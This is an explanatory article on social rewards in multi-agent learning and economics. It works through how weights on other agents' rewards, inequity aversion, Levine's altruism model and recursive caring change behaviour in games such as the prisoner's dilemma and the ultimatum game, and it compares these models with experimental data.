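# Social rewards in multi-agent learning: how agents are made to help, hinder, favour or spite one another

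## What does it mean for an agent's reward to include other agents' rewards?

A social reward is a reward signal that depends partly on how well other agents are doing. Social rewards are used in multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. They are also used in planning, in which an agent computes its actions from a model of the environment. Ordinarily, a designer gives each agent a numerical reward only for its own task. If the designer adds a term built from the other agents' rewards, the agent tends to help them when the term is positive and obstruct them when it is negative.

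Economists were the first to use a weighted sum of one's own payoff and another player's, which *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) traces to the 1880s. Later economists built many models of such interdependent preferences. From the 1960s, psychologists reached much the same sum by asking people to divide money or points between themselves and a stranger, and they call a person's preferred balance social value orientation (SVO). Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) later applied the sum to learning agents in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, and Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2022) applied it to planning robots in *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*.

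### Agents and Markov games

In this literature, an agent is anything that observes a situation and selects an action. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) presented a model of learning that allows for more than one agent, and its soccer example illustrates the basic terms. Two players compete on a grid of four squares by five. The state is everything that matters about the present moment, which here means where each player stands and which of them has the ball. The actions are to move one square north, south, east or west, or to stand still. The reward is one point for a goal.

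A policy is the rule that assigns actions to states. It may involve chance, and in Littman's game it must, because a clever defender can block any fixed manoeuvre forever. Each agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of its rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because the model multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Littman set $\gamma$ to 0.9, so a goal ten steps away is worth about a third of a goal now.

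A Markov game is the general form of this. It has a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a discount factor, a separate reward function for each agent, and a rule giving the probability of each next state based on the present state and all the agents' actions. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) still uses these ingredients more than thirty years later. Because the next state depends on everybody's actions, one agent's action affects the state in which another must act next, and so what the other can earn. Agents can help or hinder one another only because of this link.

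Littman studied the case in which the two players' rewards are exact opposites, and noted that this rules out cooperation. Most work on social rewards concerns agents whose interests partly overlap.

### The basic formula

Take two agents, $i$ and $j$. Write $r_i$ for agent $i$'s environment reward, the reward it gets from its own task before anyone adds anything (economists call this the material payoff). Agent $i$'s social reward is then

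$$u_i = r_i + w\,r_j$$

where $w$ is the social weight. Everything in the environment stays as it was. Only the quantity that agent $i$ maximises has changed.

The weight $w$ can be read as an exchange rate. An agent with $w = 1/2$ will give up as much as half a point of its own reward for each point the other gains, and an agent with $w = -1/2$ will give up as much as half a point for each point the other loses. The first is called altruism and the second spite, but here the words refer only to the sign of $w$ and imply nothing about feeling. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) highlights three values of $w$. At 0 the agent ignores the other's welfare, at 1 it values the other's reward as much as its own, and at −1 it values a point taken from the other as much as a point gained for itself.

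A designer can set $w$ above 1, but the agent may then give up more reward than the other agent gains. An agent with $w = 3$, for example, would give up two points to give the other one point, which lowers their total. With a positive weight of 1 or less, an agent never sacrifices its own reward unless the total rises. Peysakhovich and Lerer keep their experimental agents within that range for this reason, and warn that an agent that almost ignores its own reward may learn a policy that is bad for itself and wasteful for the group.

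With more agents, the formula has more terms, and their weights can differ. *How Much Does Users' Psychology Matter in Engineering Mean-Field-Type Games* (2017) gives each ordered pair of players its own weight, so one player can be altruistic towards a second, spiteful towards a third and neutral towards a fourth.

Because the formula is a sum, applying $w$ to each step's reward gives the same result as applying it to the whole return, provided that both agents' rewards have the same discount factor. This does not generally hold for nonlinear formulas, such as those that take logarithms. The effect of $w$ also depends on the scale of the rewards. If an agent earns single points and the other agent earns hundreds, a weight of 0.1 on the other's reward is enough to make it count for more than the agent's own. A reported value of $w$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the two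 rewards compare in size.

### A prisoner's dilemma, worked through

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. Two agents each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The table applies the formula to these environment rewards from one agent's point of view.

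| Agent's choice / other's choice | Agent's own reward | Other's reward | Agent's social reward | at w = −1 | at w = 1/2 | at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3w | 0 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Cooperate / defect | 0 | 5 | 5w | −5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Defect / cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect / defect | 1 | 1 | 1 + w | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |

When the other agent defects, cooperating lowers the agent's own reward by 1 point (from 1 to 0) and raises the other's by 4 (from 1 to 5). If the agent values each of the other's points at $w$ of its own, cooperating is worthwhile when $4w > 1$, that is, when $w$ exceeds 1/4. When the other agent cooperates, cooperating lowers the agent's own reward by 2 points and raises the other's by 3, so it is worthwhile only when $w$ exceeds 2/3.

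Below 1/4, defection is dominant, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the other agent does. Above 2/3, cooperation is dominant. In between, the agent does best by doing the opposite of the other, cooperating with a defector and defecting against a cooperator. A defector gains a lot from the agent's cooperation, while a cooperator is already doing fairly well, so moderate regard for the other justifies the sacrifice only for a defector.

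Unless they choose at random, two agents who both have $w = 1/2$ therefore settle only where one cooperates and the other defects, earning 0 and 5 respectively. Their total of 5 is well above the 2 that two selfish agents would get, but one agent gets all of it, and the formula doesn't determine which one. If each expects the other to cooperate, both defect and earn 1 apiece, as two selfish agents would.

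Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives the thresholds for any prisoner's dilemma. They are $(P-S)/(T-P)$ and $(T-R)/(R-S)$, where $T$ is the reward for defecting against a cooperator, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. Each threshold is what the agent loses by cooperating divided by what the other agent gains. However, Hashidate's proposition makes an agent's cooperation depend on the *opponent's* weight. This holds in the equilibrium where both agents randomise, because each agent's chance of cooperating has to leave the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. With the payoffs above and a shared weight, this chance is $(4w-1)/(1+w)$, which rises from 0 at $w = 1/4$ to 1 at $w = 2/3$. Outside that equilibrium, cooperation depends on the agent's own weight, so an agent with $w = 0$ defects however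 altruistic its partner is.

At $w = -1$ each agent maximises the difference between its own reward and the other's. One agent's social reward is $r_i - r_j$ and the other's is $r_j - r_i$, so the two always add up to zero. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a zero-sum game, the kind Littman studied, and mutual cooperation no longer has any advantage over mutual defection because both give each agent a social reward of 0. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum when both weights are −1. When both are +1, the agents have identical social rewards and the game becomes fully cooperative.

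At $w = 1$, the table shows a social reward of 6 for mutual cooperation, but each agent still earns only 3 from the environment. We have to look at the environment rewards to know whether a social reward has made agents better off, because social rewards change with $w$ even when the agents' behaviour does not.

### Motive and behaviour

Altruism and spite describe what an agent maximises, while helping and hindering describe behaviour that makes another agent's goal easier or harder to reach, whatever the motive. A positive weight on another agent's reward often leads to helping and a negative weight to hindering, but neither is guaranteed. In one pair of scenarios in *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*, a yellow robot on a ten-by-ten grid has the task of watering a tree. A red robot with a weight of 2 on the yellow robot's reward moves the watering can towards the tree, and with a weight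 of −1 it keeps blocking the can.

A selfish agent may help another because doing so increases its own reward. In the Stag Hunt, which Peysakhovich and Lerer study, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if both come, and gathering mushrooms, which is safe. In their experiments, a joint hunt gives each player 2 points, gathering gives 1, and hunting alone gives less than 1. A selfish player who expects its partner to hunt will join for its own 2 points, which also spares the partner from hunting alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that giving even one of the two players a larger positive weight on the other's reward widens the range of initial beliefs from which both end up hunting. A designer who cares only about their own agent's points therefore has a reason to make that agent altruistic.

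Less intuitively, altruism can also do damage. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) considers a large population playing a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 21 for mutual cooperation, 20 for mutual defection, 22 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for cooperating with a defector. Selfish agents all defect and average 20. Altruists, who act to raise total welfare (in effect $w = 1$), face thresholds in the opposite order from those in the worked example. When an agent cooperates with a cooperator instead of defecting, it lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 20. When it cooperates with a defector, it lowers its own payoff by 19 and raises the other's by only 2. An altruist therefore does best by matching what the others do.

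If altruists make up about 47 per cent of the population or more, the group can reach an equilibrium in which about 47 per cent of agents cooperate. Total welfare is at its minimum there, so a small change in the number of cooperators barely affects it, and altruists are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The average reward is about 16, a fifth less than selfish agents would get, even though no agent puts a negative weight on another's reward. This is a worst case, and the equilibrium is unstable. If slightly more agents cooperated, every altruist would gain by cooperating, and if slightly fewer did, every altruist would gain by defecting, so a population that adjusts its choices step by step would tend to drift away from it.

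An observer may also be unable to infer an agent's motive from its behaviour because, as Villin and Dimitrakakis point out, the same action could come from a desire to help, harm or manipulate. In the worked example, an agent that always defects might have a weight of −1, 0 or 0.2. An observer could not tell whether it was spiteful, selfish or mildly altruistic, however many rounds of that one game it played as separate one-shot choices.

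### Which reward does the added term contain?

So far $r_j$ has stood for the other agent's environment reward. This is the simplest reading, and it makes the formula complete because the two rewards can be added once both agents have acted. But the other agent may have a social reward of its own, and a designer may choose to use that as $r_j$ instead.

An agent's reward can include either another agent's environment reward or its full social reward, and the choice matters when a third agent is present. Suppose robot A puts a positive weight on the reward of robot B, whose task is to water a plant, and B puts a positive weight on the reward of robot C, whose task is to move boxes. If A's added term contains only B's environment reward, A helps with the watering and gains nothing when the boxes move. If it contains B's full social reward, A also gains when C's boxes move. If B is instead spiteful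 towards C, A still just helps with the watering when its added term contains B's environment reward, but including B's full social reward gives A a reason to join in hindering C.

Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs*, argue that the economic models they know of use only the first reading, in which a player can help another player but cannot help one whose own goal is to help a third. Under the second reading, when two agents each include the other's full social reward, each reward is defined in terms of the other, so one must either solve the resulting equations or cut off the nesting at a fixed depth.

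Both readings assume that the agent knows the other's reward, which is often untrue. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes agents trained on their own reward plus a weighted sum of everyone else's, and notes that the method works only if each agent can see what the others receive. An experimenter can give agents this information in a simulation, but a robot in a kitchen can't directly observe the reward of the person beside it. Planning also requires more information than learning, because a learner can use the other's rewards as they arrive, whereas a planner has to predict them for actions nobody has taken yet.

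The remaining option is to use an estimate of the other agent's reward, either its environment reward or its full social reward. *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* uses both, depending on the depth of nesting, and the robot infers them from the other agent's movements. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) uses a simpler method. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees happen to the other, to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place.

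If the two agents have the same reward function, this recovers the other's reward, up to errors in the learned model. If their reward functions differ, the agent projects its own preferences onto the other. Imagine an agent that earns points for apples and puts a positive weight on the reward of a partner that earns points only for pears. The agent's estimate of the partner's reward rises whenever the partner picks up an apple, so it will leave apples in the partner's path. It may also clear pears out of the path to do so, which would leave the partner worse off than if the agent had ignored it, even though the weight is positive.

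## Which formulas have been used, and what does each make an agent do?

With a fixed weight, an agent values a point for the other agent the same whether the other is rich or poor, and whether it has been generous or hostile. Most of the other formulas make that value depend on either the other agent's wealth or its past behaviour. Even a small change of this kind can turn the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section into a different game.

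### The weight as an angle

Psychologists often express the fixed weight as an angle. They plot a person's own outcome along the horizontal axis and the other person's up the vertical axis, and social value orientation is the direction in which the person would most like to move. For an angle $\theta$ the social reward is

$$u_i = \cos\theta\; r_i + \sin\theta\; r_j$$

Dividing both terms by $\cos\theta$ gives $r_i + \tan\theta\; r_j$, which doesn't change the agent's choices if $\theta$ is between −90° and 90°. So $w = \tan\theta$, and a selfish agent has an angle of 0°, an agent with $w = 1$ has 45°, and one with $w = -1$ has −45°. In the prisoner's dilemma (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 when only one defects), the thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 become about 14° and 34°, so cooperation is dominant from about 34°. The angle adds only weightings that no finite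 $w$ can express. At 90° an agent cares only about the other's reward, and beyond 90° it counts its own reward as a loss.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, use the name SVO for a different formula. Their agents have a target angle $\theta^*$ and lose reward for missing it:

$$u_i = r_i - k\,\left|\theta^* - \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)\right|$$

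Here $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other agents, and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper writes $k$ as $w$, but it is not a social weight.) In the prisoner's dilemma, both equal outcomes have an angle of 45°, exploiting a cooperator has an angle of 0°, and being exploited has an angle of 90°. An agent with a target of 45° loses about $0.79k$ in either unequal outcome. If $k$ is above about 2.5, it cooperates with a cooperator. It never cooperates with a defector, because it would lose a point and also incur the penalty. An agent with a linear SVO of 45° would cooperate with both.

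The difference also shows at 0°, the target that McKee and colleagues call individualistic. For any given positive reward of its own, an agent with this target loses a little when the others do well, so it is slightly spiteful, whereas a linear agent at 0° would be indifferent. Doubling everybody's rewards leaves the angle and the penalty unchanged, so the penalty becomes smaller relative to the rewards, and $k$ needs tuning for each environment. McKee and colleagues set $k$ to 0.2 in one game and 0.1 in another. In both, populations with a target of 90° earned far more in total than populations at 0°.

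### When it matters who is ahead

Two experiments are hard to reconcile with any fixed weight on another person's payoff. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of some money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. In the dictator game, the second person has no say. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, report that responders reject offers below 20 per cent with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6, and that dictators give away 10 to 25 per cent on average. Someone who rejects \$2 out of \$10 pays \$2 to cost the proposer \$8, which implies a weight below −1/4. Giving money away dollar for dollar implies a weight above 1. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, point out that the same people do both, and that SVO can't account for this because it has to class a person as either altruistic or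 envious.

Inequity aversion, which Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999, lets the sign of the weight depend on who has more:

$$u_i = r_i - \alpha\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \beta\max(r_i - r_j,\,0)$$

The first penalty applies when agent $i$ is behind and the second when it is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead ($\alpha \ge \beta \ge 0$), and they keep $\beta$ below 1 so that no agent would throw away its own money just to close a gap. An agent that is ahead has a social weight of $\beta/(1-\beta)$, and an agent that is behind has one of $-\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. The same agent is therefore altruistic towards poorer agents and spiteful towards richer ones. A responder with $\alpha = 1$ would reject any offer below a third of the total. A dictator would share equally if $\beta$ exceeded 1/2 and otherwise keep everything, but many real dictators give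 something in between.

With more than two agents, the formula averages the gaps between agent $i$ and each of the others. A rival formula, published by Bolton and Ockenfels in 2000, uses only an agent's share of the total. Fehr and Schmidt note that under this formula, an agent with less than an equal share would want to reduce any other agent's income, even that of a poorer agent.

Charness and Rabin (2000), in *Social Preferences*, doubted that people dislike inequality as such. In their formula an agent cares about its own reward, about whoever has least, and about the total:

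$$u_i = (1-c)\,r_i + c\,\big[\,m\min(r_1,\dots,r_n) + (1-m)(r_1+\dots+r_n)\,\big]$$

The number $c$ is the agent's concern for the group, and $m$ is the part of that concern that goes to the worst-off. With two agents, the formula again gives the other's reward a weight that depends on who is ahead. The weight is $c(1-m)$ for an agent that is behind and $c/(1-cm)$ for one that is ahead. It is never negative, so the agent accepts every ultimatum offer, and Charness and Rabin need to add reciprocity to explain rejections. If $m = 0$, the weight is fixed at $c$. If $m = 1$, the formula is inequity aversion without the envy, with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = c$.

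The table gives one agent's social reward in the prisoner's dilemma under three of these formulas.

| Agent's choice / other's choice | Own and other's environment reward | Fixed weight, w = 1/2 | Inequity aversion, α = 1, β = 0.6 | Worst-off and total, c = 0.6, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 3, 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 3.9 |
| Cooperate / defect | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −5 | 1.5 |
| Defect / cooperate | 5, 0 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
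| Defect / defect | 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.3 |

The agent with the fixed weight does the opposite of its partner, the inequity-averse agent copies its partner, and the third agent cooperates whatever the partner does. (With other values of $c$ and $m$, the third formula can also produce either of the first two patterns.)

For the inequity-averse agent, exploiting a cooperator yields $5 - 5\beta$, so cooperating is at least as good once $\beta$ reaches 0.4. Hashidate gives the general threshold as $(T-R)/(T-S)$. Against a defector, cooperating yields $-5\alpha$ and defecting yields 1, so the agent defects however large $\beta$ is. Above the threshold, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both stable, which makes the prisoner's dilemma a kind of Stag Hunt. A fixed weight above 2/3 eliminates mutual defection as a stable outcome, which no amount of inequity aversion can do.

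This is because a fixed weight responds to how much the other agent gains, while inequity aversion responds to how the two agents' final payoffs compare. An agent that cooperates with a defector gives up 1 point so that the other gains 4, while one that cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 so that the other gains 3. A smaller positive weight is therefore enough to make an agent help a defector. For an inequity-averse agent, cooperating with a defector is the worst outcome, because the defector ends up 5 points ahead, whereas cooperating with a cooperator removes a gap of 5. In this game, no fixed weight can make an agent cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, since the weight would have to be both above 2/3 and below 1/4. A fixed weight can do so with other payoffs, as in the population game of Hill, Brown and Paarporn.

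Although $\alpha$ plays no part in the 0.4 threshold, it determines how risky cooperation feels. An agent that is unsure of its partner should cooperate only if it puts the chance of the partner cooperating above

$$\frac{1+5\alpha}{5\alpha+5\beta-1}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.6$, an agent will cooperate only if it is at least 86 per cent sure that its partner will too. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) gives the population that Fehr and Schmidt originally assumed: 40 per cent of people had a $\beta$ of 0.6 and the rest had 0.25 or 0, while $\alpha$ was 4 for 10 per cent, 1 for 30 per cent and below 1 for everyone else. Because $\beta$ cannot exceed $\alpha$, the 40 per cent who might cooperate must be the people with an $\alpha$ of 1 or 4. Those with an $\alpha$ of 4 need to be at least 95 per cent sure of their partner. A random stranger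 has at most a 40 per cent chance of being willing to cooperate, so if everyone knew these figures, everyone would defect.

### When it matters what the other agent is like

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, keeps the formula linear but makes the weight depend on the other player's character:

$$u_i = r_i + \sum_{j\ne i}\frac{a_i+\lambda a_j}{1+\lambda}\;r_j$$

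Each player has a coefficient $a$ between −1 and 1, positive for altruists and negative for spiteful players. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the weight a player gives someone depends on that person's own coefficient. At $\lambda = 0$, each player gives everyone else a fixed weight, and at $\lambda = 1$, the weight is the average of the two players' coefficients. Players can't see each other's coefficients and have to infer them from what others do, so every move is a signal as well as a way of earning money.

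Levine used data from ultimatum games that Roth and colleagues had run in four countries, taking only the last of ten rounds, when players had had time to learn. Of 130 proposers dividing \$10, 28 per cent demanded about \$5 for themselves, 52 per cent about \$6 and 20 per cent about \$7 or more. Responders accepted all the \$5 demands, 82 per cent of the \$6 demands and 65 per cent of the highest ones. Levine treats the 82 per cent as 80. He assigns the three demands to three types of player: altruistic, normal and spiteful. The same types, in the same proportions, must account for the acceptances.

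A fixed weight fails at this point because the spite needed to explain why people reject offers is too strong to explain what they propose. If 65 per cent accept a \$7 demand, and the altruists make up only 28 per cent, then some normal players must be accepting it and others rejecting it, so they must be indifferent. Accepting gives a responder \$3 and the proposer \$7, so indifference means $3 + 7w = 0$, or $w = -3/7$. For a proposer with that weight, demanding \$6 is worth $0.8 \times (6 - \tfrac{3}{7}\times 4)$, or \$3.43, and demanding \$7 is worth $0.65 \times (7 - \tfrac{3}{7}\times 3)$, or \$3.71. Normal players ought therefore to demand \$7, but they are by definition the ones who demanded \$6.

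If $\lambda$ is positive, both can be true of one person. A \$7 demand shows that the proposer is spiteful, which lowers the responder's weight on the proposer. Levine settled on $\lambda = 0.45$, with coefficients of −0.9 for the spiteful type and −0.22 for the normal type. A normal player's weight on a known spiteful player is then $(-0.22 - 0.45\times 0.9)/1.45$, or about −0.43, which matches the −3/7 needed to explain the rejections. The same player's weight on the sort of person who accepts a \$6 demand is only about −0.16. This makes the \$6 demand worth \$4.27 to a normal player and the \$7 demand \$4.25, so the model correctly predicts that the player demands \$6, but by a margin of only two cents. The ultimatum data only restrict $\lambda$ to between about 0.22 and 0.58, though Levine found it difficult to get a fit below 0.35 or above 0.49. Within that narrower range, Levine chose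 the values "somewhat arbitrarily".

The altruists' coefficient of 0.29 comes from another experiment, the centipede game, because altruists accept every ultimatum demand, which reveals little about how altruistic they are. Two players take turns, and each can take 80 per cent of a pot, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles the pot. At the fourth and last move, the second player can take \$3.20 and leave the other \$0.80, or pass and get \$1.60 while the other gets \$6.40. Eighteen per cent of the second players who got that far passed. An altruist facing another altruist is indifferent between the two options if $a$ is 2/7, or about 0.29.

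With every parameter now fixed, Levine tested the model on the earlier moves. The error was how much a player lost by departing from the best choice under the theory, given how the other players actually behaved. The average loss per player per game was about 1.5 cents under the altruism model and about 14.5 cents under the assumption that everyone is selfish. Most of the selfish model's losses came from players who took the money too early, since so many opponents passed that even a selfish player should have kept passing until the last move. The altruism model did well for one fitted mainly to a different game, though both experiments involved two players and small sums.

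The formula also has to explain why people who reject unfair offers look entirely selfish in markets. When nine buyers bid for an object worth \$10 to each of them, the price climbs to \$9.95 or \$10, as selfish theory predicts. Levine shows that altruism and spite need not change this result, because a buyer who bids low just loses the object to another buyer. Similar reasoning applies to inequity aversion. In an example from Fehr and Charness, two responders are offered 3 per cent of the sum being divided, and either can accept. A responder who expects the other to accept can't prevent the unequal division by refusing, so may as well take the money.

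Levine's model fits public-goods games less well. In the experiment he examines, people in groups of 4 or 10 decided how many tokens to put into a common pool, and each token paid every member either 0.3 or 0.75 of its value. The model predicts that nobody contributes at the lower return, and that the altruists, 28 per cent of players, contribute everything at the higher one. At the lower return, players contributed 0 per cent of tokens in groups of 4 and 7 per cent in groups of 10. At the higher return, they contributed 29 and 24 per cent. The overall level is about right, but at the higher return the larger groups contributed less, even though each token benefits more people there and an altruist has more reason to give it. Levine attributes this to sampling error, since there were only 12 observations in the smaller groups. Most contributors also gave only some of their tokens, whereas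 a linear formula implies that they give all or none. Players stayed in the same groups throughout, so they may also have been building reputations, which the model leaves out.

The model fits other results less well. Because every coefficient is below 1, it predicts that dictators give nothing. It also predicts that a fifth of people will pay to hurt a stranger, but Levine cites a four-player experiment in which players had that chance and showed very little spite. This suggests that people retaliate for what someone has done as well as for what the act reveals about that person. In Rotemberg's later variant, which Fehr and Schmidt describe, the weight the responder puts on the proposer's payoff drops sharply once the proposer seems less altruistic than some minimum. This matches the sudden switch from goodwill to hostility in ultimatum games, but the variant needs a further assumption to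 explain how dictators behave.

The fitted model also does badly on the prisoner's dilemma. An altruist's weight is about 0.13 on a random stranger and 0.29 on a known altruist. The first is below the 1/4 needed to cooperate with a defector, and both are far below the 2/3 needed to cooperate with a cooperator. All three types should therefore defect against strangers, yet Hashidate describes cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas as pervasive. Inequity aversion could explain this cooperation, since people who are too optimistic about their partners may cooperate, but in Levine's model, with these payoffs, optimism does not lead to cooperation.

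### Which formula fits people best?

In both inequity aversion and Charness and Rabin's formula, people value a stranger's payoff more when they are ahead of the stranger than when they are behind. When they are behind, however, inequity aversion implies that they would give up some of their own payoff to reduce the stranger's, while a concern for the total payoff implies that they would still give up something to help.

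Charness and Rabin tested this in a set of 29 small games with 467 participants. In one game, a person chose between 400 for each player and a split that gave themselves 375 and the other person 750. An inequity-averse person should take the equal split, which pays them more and avoids falling behind, but about half chose the unequal one. When the chooser got 400 either way, 69 per cent let the other person have 750. This second result is weaker evidence than it appears, because a selfish person would be indifferent between the two options. The first result shows a real but very small sacrifice. Giving up 25 so that someone else gains 350 requires a weight of only 1/14 on the other person's payoff, which is far too small to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

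In *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences and a New Model*, Cox and Sadiraj gave 30 dictators and their partners the same starting amount and tripled whatever a dictator gave away. Any gift left the dictator with less than the partner, yet 19 of the 30 gave something. The average gift was \$3.60 out of a possible \$10, which left the partners with more than twice as much as the dictators.

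This looks like a win for a concern with the total, but the same paper goes on to test that formula and finds that it does worse. In one experiment, dictators could raise the total for a group of four at no cost to themselves and without harming the worst-off person. The catch was that three other people would get \$5, \$7 and \$38 instead of \$5, \$20 and \$20. Only 5 of 33 did so. In another, the total was fixed and the dictators could raise the lowest payoff as far as possible, again for free, and only 2 of 32 did so. Cox and Sadiraj conclude that people are altruistic in a curved way, so that an extra dollar for somebody matters less the more that person already has. Their two-person formula is

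$$u_i = \frac{r_i^{\,s} + w\,r_j^{\,s}}{s}$$

with $w$ between 0 and 1, and $s$ below 1 but not 0. It can also explain partial gifts, where a fixed weight would mean giving either everything or nothing. But it never makes anyone want to reduce another's payoff, so it can't explain rejected offers without some account of intentions.

Differences in who took part may explain some of the disagreement. Fehr and Charness collect studies that sort people into types by offering them many different trade-offs, some when they are ahead of the other person and some when they are behind. In five student samples, between 7 and 12 per cent of people were inequality averse and between 28 and 50 per cent were altruistic. In four broad population samples, between 23 and 68 per cent were inequality averse, which would help explain why experiments on undergraduates found so little inequality aversion. But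 the broad samples also differ from one another. The Danish sample was 47 per cent altruistic and 23 per cent inequality averse, while a German one was 13 per cent altruistic and 65 per cent inequality averse, so the difference between students and everyone else can't fully explain the disagreement.

Nunnari and Pozzi combined 289 estimates of the two inequity-aversion parameters from 40 articles and found averages of 0.47 for $\alpha$ and 0.33 for $\beta$, which suggests that people on average dislike being behind as well as ahead. But about 40 per cent of the estimates of $\alpha$ were zero or negative, and $\alpha$ exceeded $\beta$ in only 57 of the 140 studies or samples that estimated both, although the original model assumes that $\alpha$ is always at least as large. The average $\beta$ is also below the 0.4 needed for cooperation in our prisoner's dilemma. The estimates also vary with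 the task. In another version of this meta-analysis, which Fehr and Charness cite, $\alpha$ averaged 0.27 in dictator games and 0.73 in strategic games, where people may see each other as opponents. This makes it hard to regard $\alpha$ as a fixed trait that one could measure in one setting and apply in another.

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, compared 526 formulas on the choices of 73 students. They drew the payoffs at random to distinguish altruism from a dislike of inequality. The usual dictator game with a fixed sum can't do this, because every dollar given away both helps the other person and narrows the gap. After penalising complexity, they selected a formula with seven parameters. It has separate terms for one's own payoff, the other's payoff, being ahead and being behind, and an exponent that makes large amounts count more than proportionally.

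In these data, most participants put a positive weight on a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much on their own. They also disliked being ahead more than being behind, the opposite of what the inequity-aversion model assumes. But when they had to predict other people's choices, they initially guessed that others would dislike being behind more, as if they expected others to be more envious than they were. The participants were students who had eight seconds for each decision and played for points between 1 and 5 in return for course credit, so the exact numbers may not carry over to decisions about money.

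These dictator games don't test Levine's idea that the weight depends on the other person's character, because the other person does nothing. Some of Charness and Rabin's games provide some evidence, because the other player acts first. In one, the other player turned down 550 each before the chooser decided between 400 each and the 375–750 split. The share choosing to help fell from about half to about a tenth, much as one would expect if the refusal made the other player seem selfish. But when the other player had instead turned down 800 for themselves and nothing for the chooser, only 38 per cent helped. Under Levine's formula, such a generous move should have raised the share above half.

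## What happens when agents care about each other's caring?

The formulas in the previous section build an agent's social reward from environment rewards. If two agents instead value each other's full social rewards, each reward is defined in terms of the other. With only two agents, this circularity usually doesn't change how either behaves. It matters more when the weights are large or there is a third agent.

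### Two agents

Let $w_{12}$ be the weight that agent 1 puts on agent 2's full social reward, and $w_{21}$ the weight that agent 2 puts on agent 1's:

$$u_1 = r_1 + w_{12}\,u_2, \qquad u_2 = r_2 + w_{21}\,u_1$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $u_1 = r_1 + w_{12}r_2 + w_{12}w_{21}u_1$, and collecting the $u_1$ terms gives

$$u_1 = \frac{r_1 + w_{12}\,r_2}{1 - w_{12}w_{21}}$$

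The numerator is the basic formula, with agent 2's environment reward in it, and the denominator is a constant. As long as $w_{12}w_{21}$ is below 1, the constant is positive, so dividing by it changes the size of agent 1's social reward but not which outcomes agent 1 prefers. If both weights are 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma used so far, every social reward grows by a third. Mutual cooperation is worth 6 instead of 4.5 (the agent's own 3 points plus half of the other agent's social reward of 6). The thresholds for cooperating stay at 1/4 and 2/3.

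The constant is the sum of a series of echoes. When agent 1 gains a point, agent 2 gains $w_{21}$, which gives agent 1 a further $w_{12}w_{21}$, and so on. If the echoes shrink, they add up to $1/(1-w_{12}w_{21})$. *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) discusses an objection by Bell and Keeney that this counts the same pleasure twice, since someone who enjoys a meal also enjoys a companion's delight at that enjoyment. But in the two-agent formula, the double counting doesn't affect choices, because the echoes multiply both environment rewards by the same amount.

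Mutual affection doesn't give two agents the same preferences either. Agent 1 values a point for agent 2 at $w_{12}$ points of its own, while agent 2 values a point of its own at $1/w_{21}$ points for agent 1. These rates agree only if $w_{12}w_{21} = 1$, and the formula breaks down in that case.

The result depends on how the designer defines the weights. Simon and colleagues make them sum to one, so an agent who cares more about others cares less about its own reward. Suppose each agent's social reward is half its own environment reward and half the other's social reward. Agent 1's social reward then works out to two-thirds of its own environment reward, $r_1$, plus one-third of agent 2's, $r_2$, so its effective weight on $r_2$ relative to $r_1$ is 1/2. If agent 2 becomes more altruistic and reduces the share of its own environment reward to 0.2, agent 1's effective weight on $r_2$ also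 falls to 0.2. Agent 2 now values its own reward less, so agent 1 has less reason to provide it. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is enough to make agent 1 defect whatever agent 2 does.

### When the equations fail

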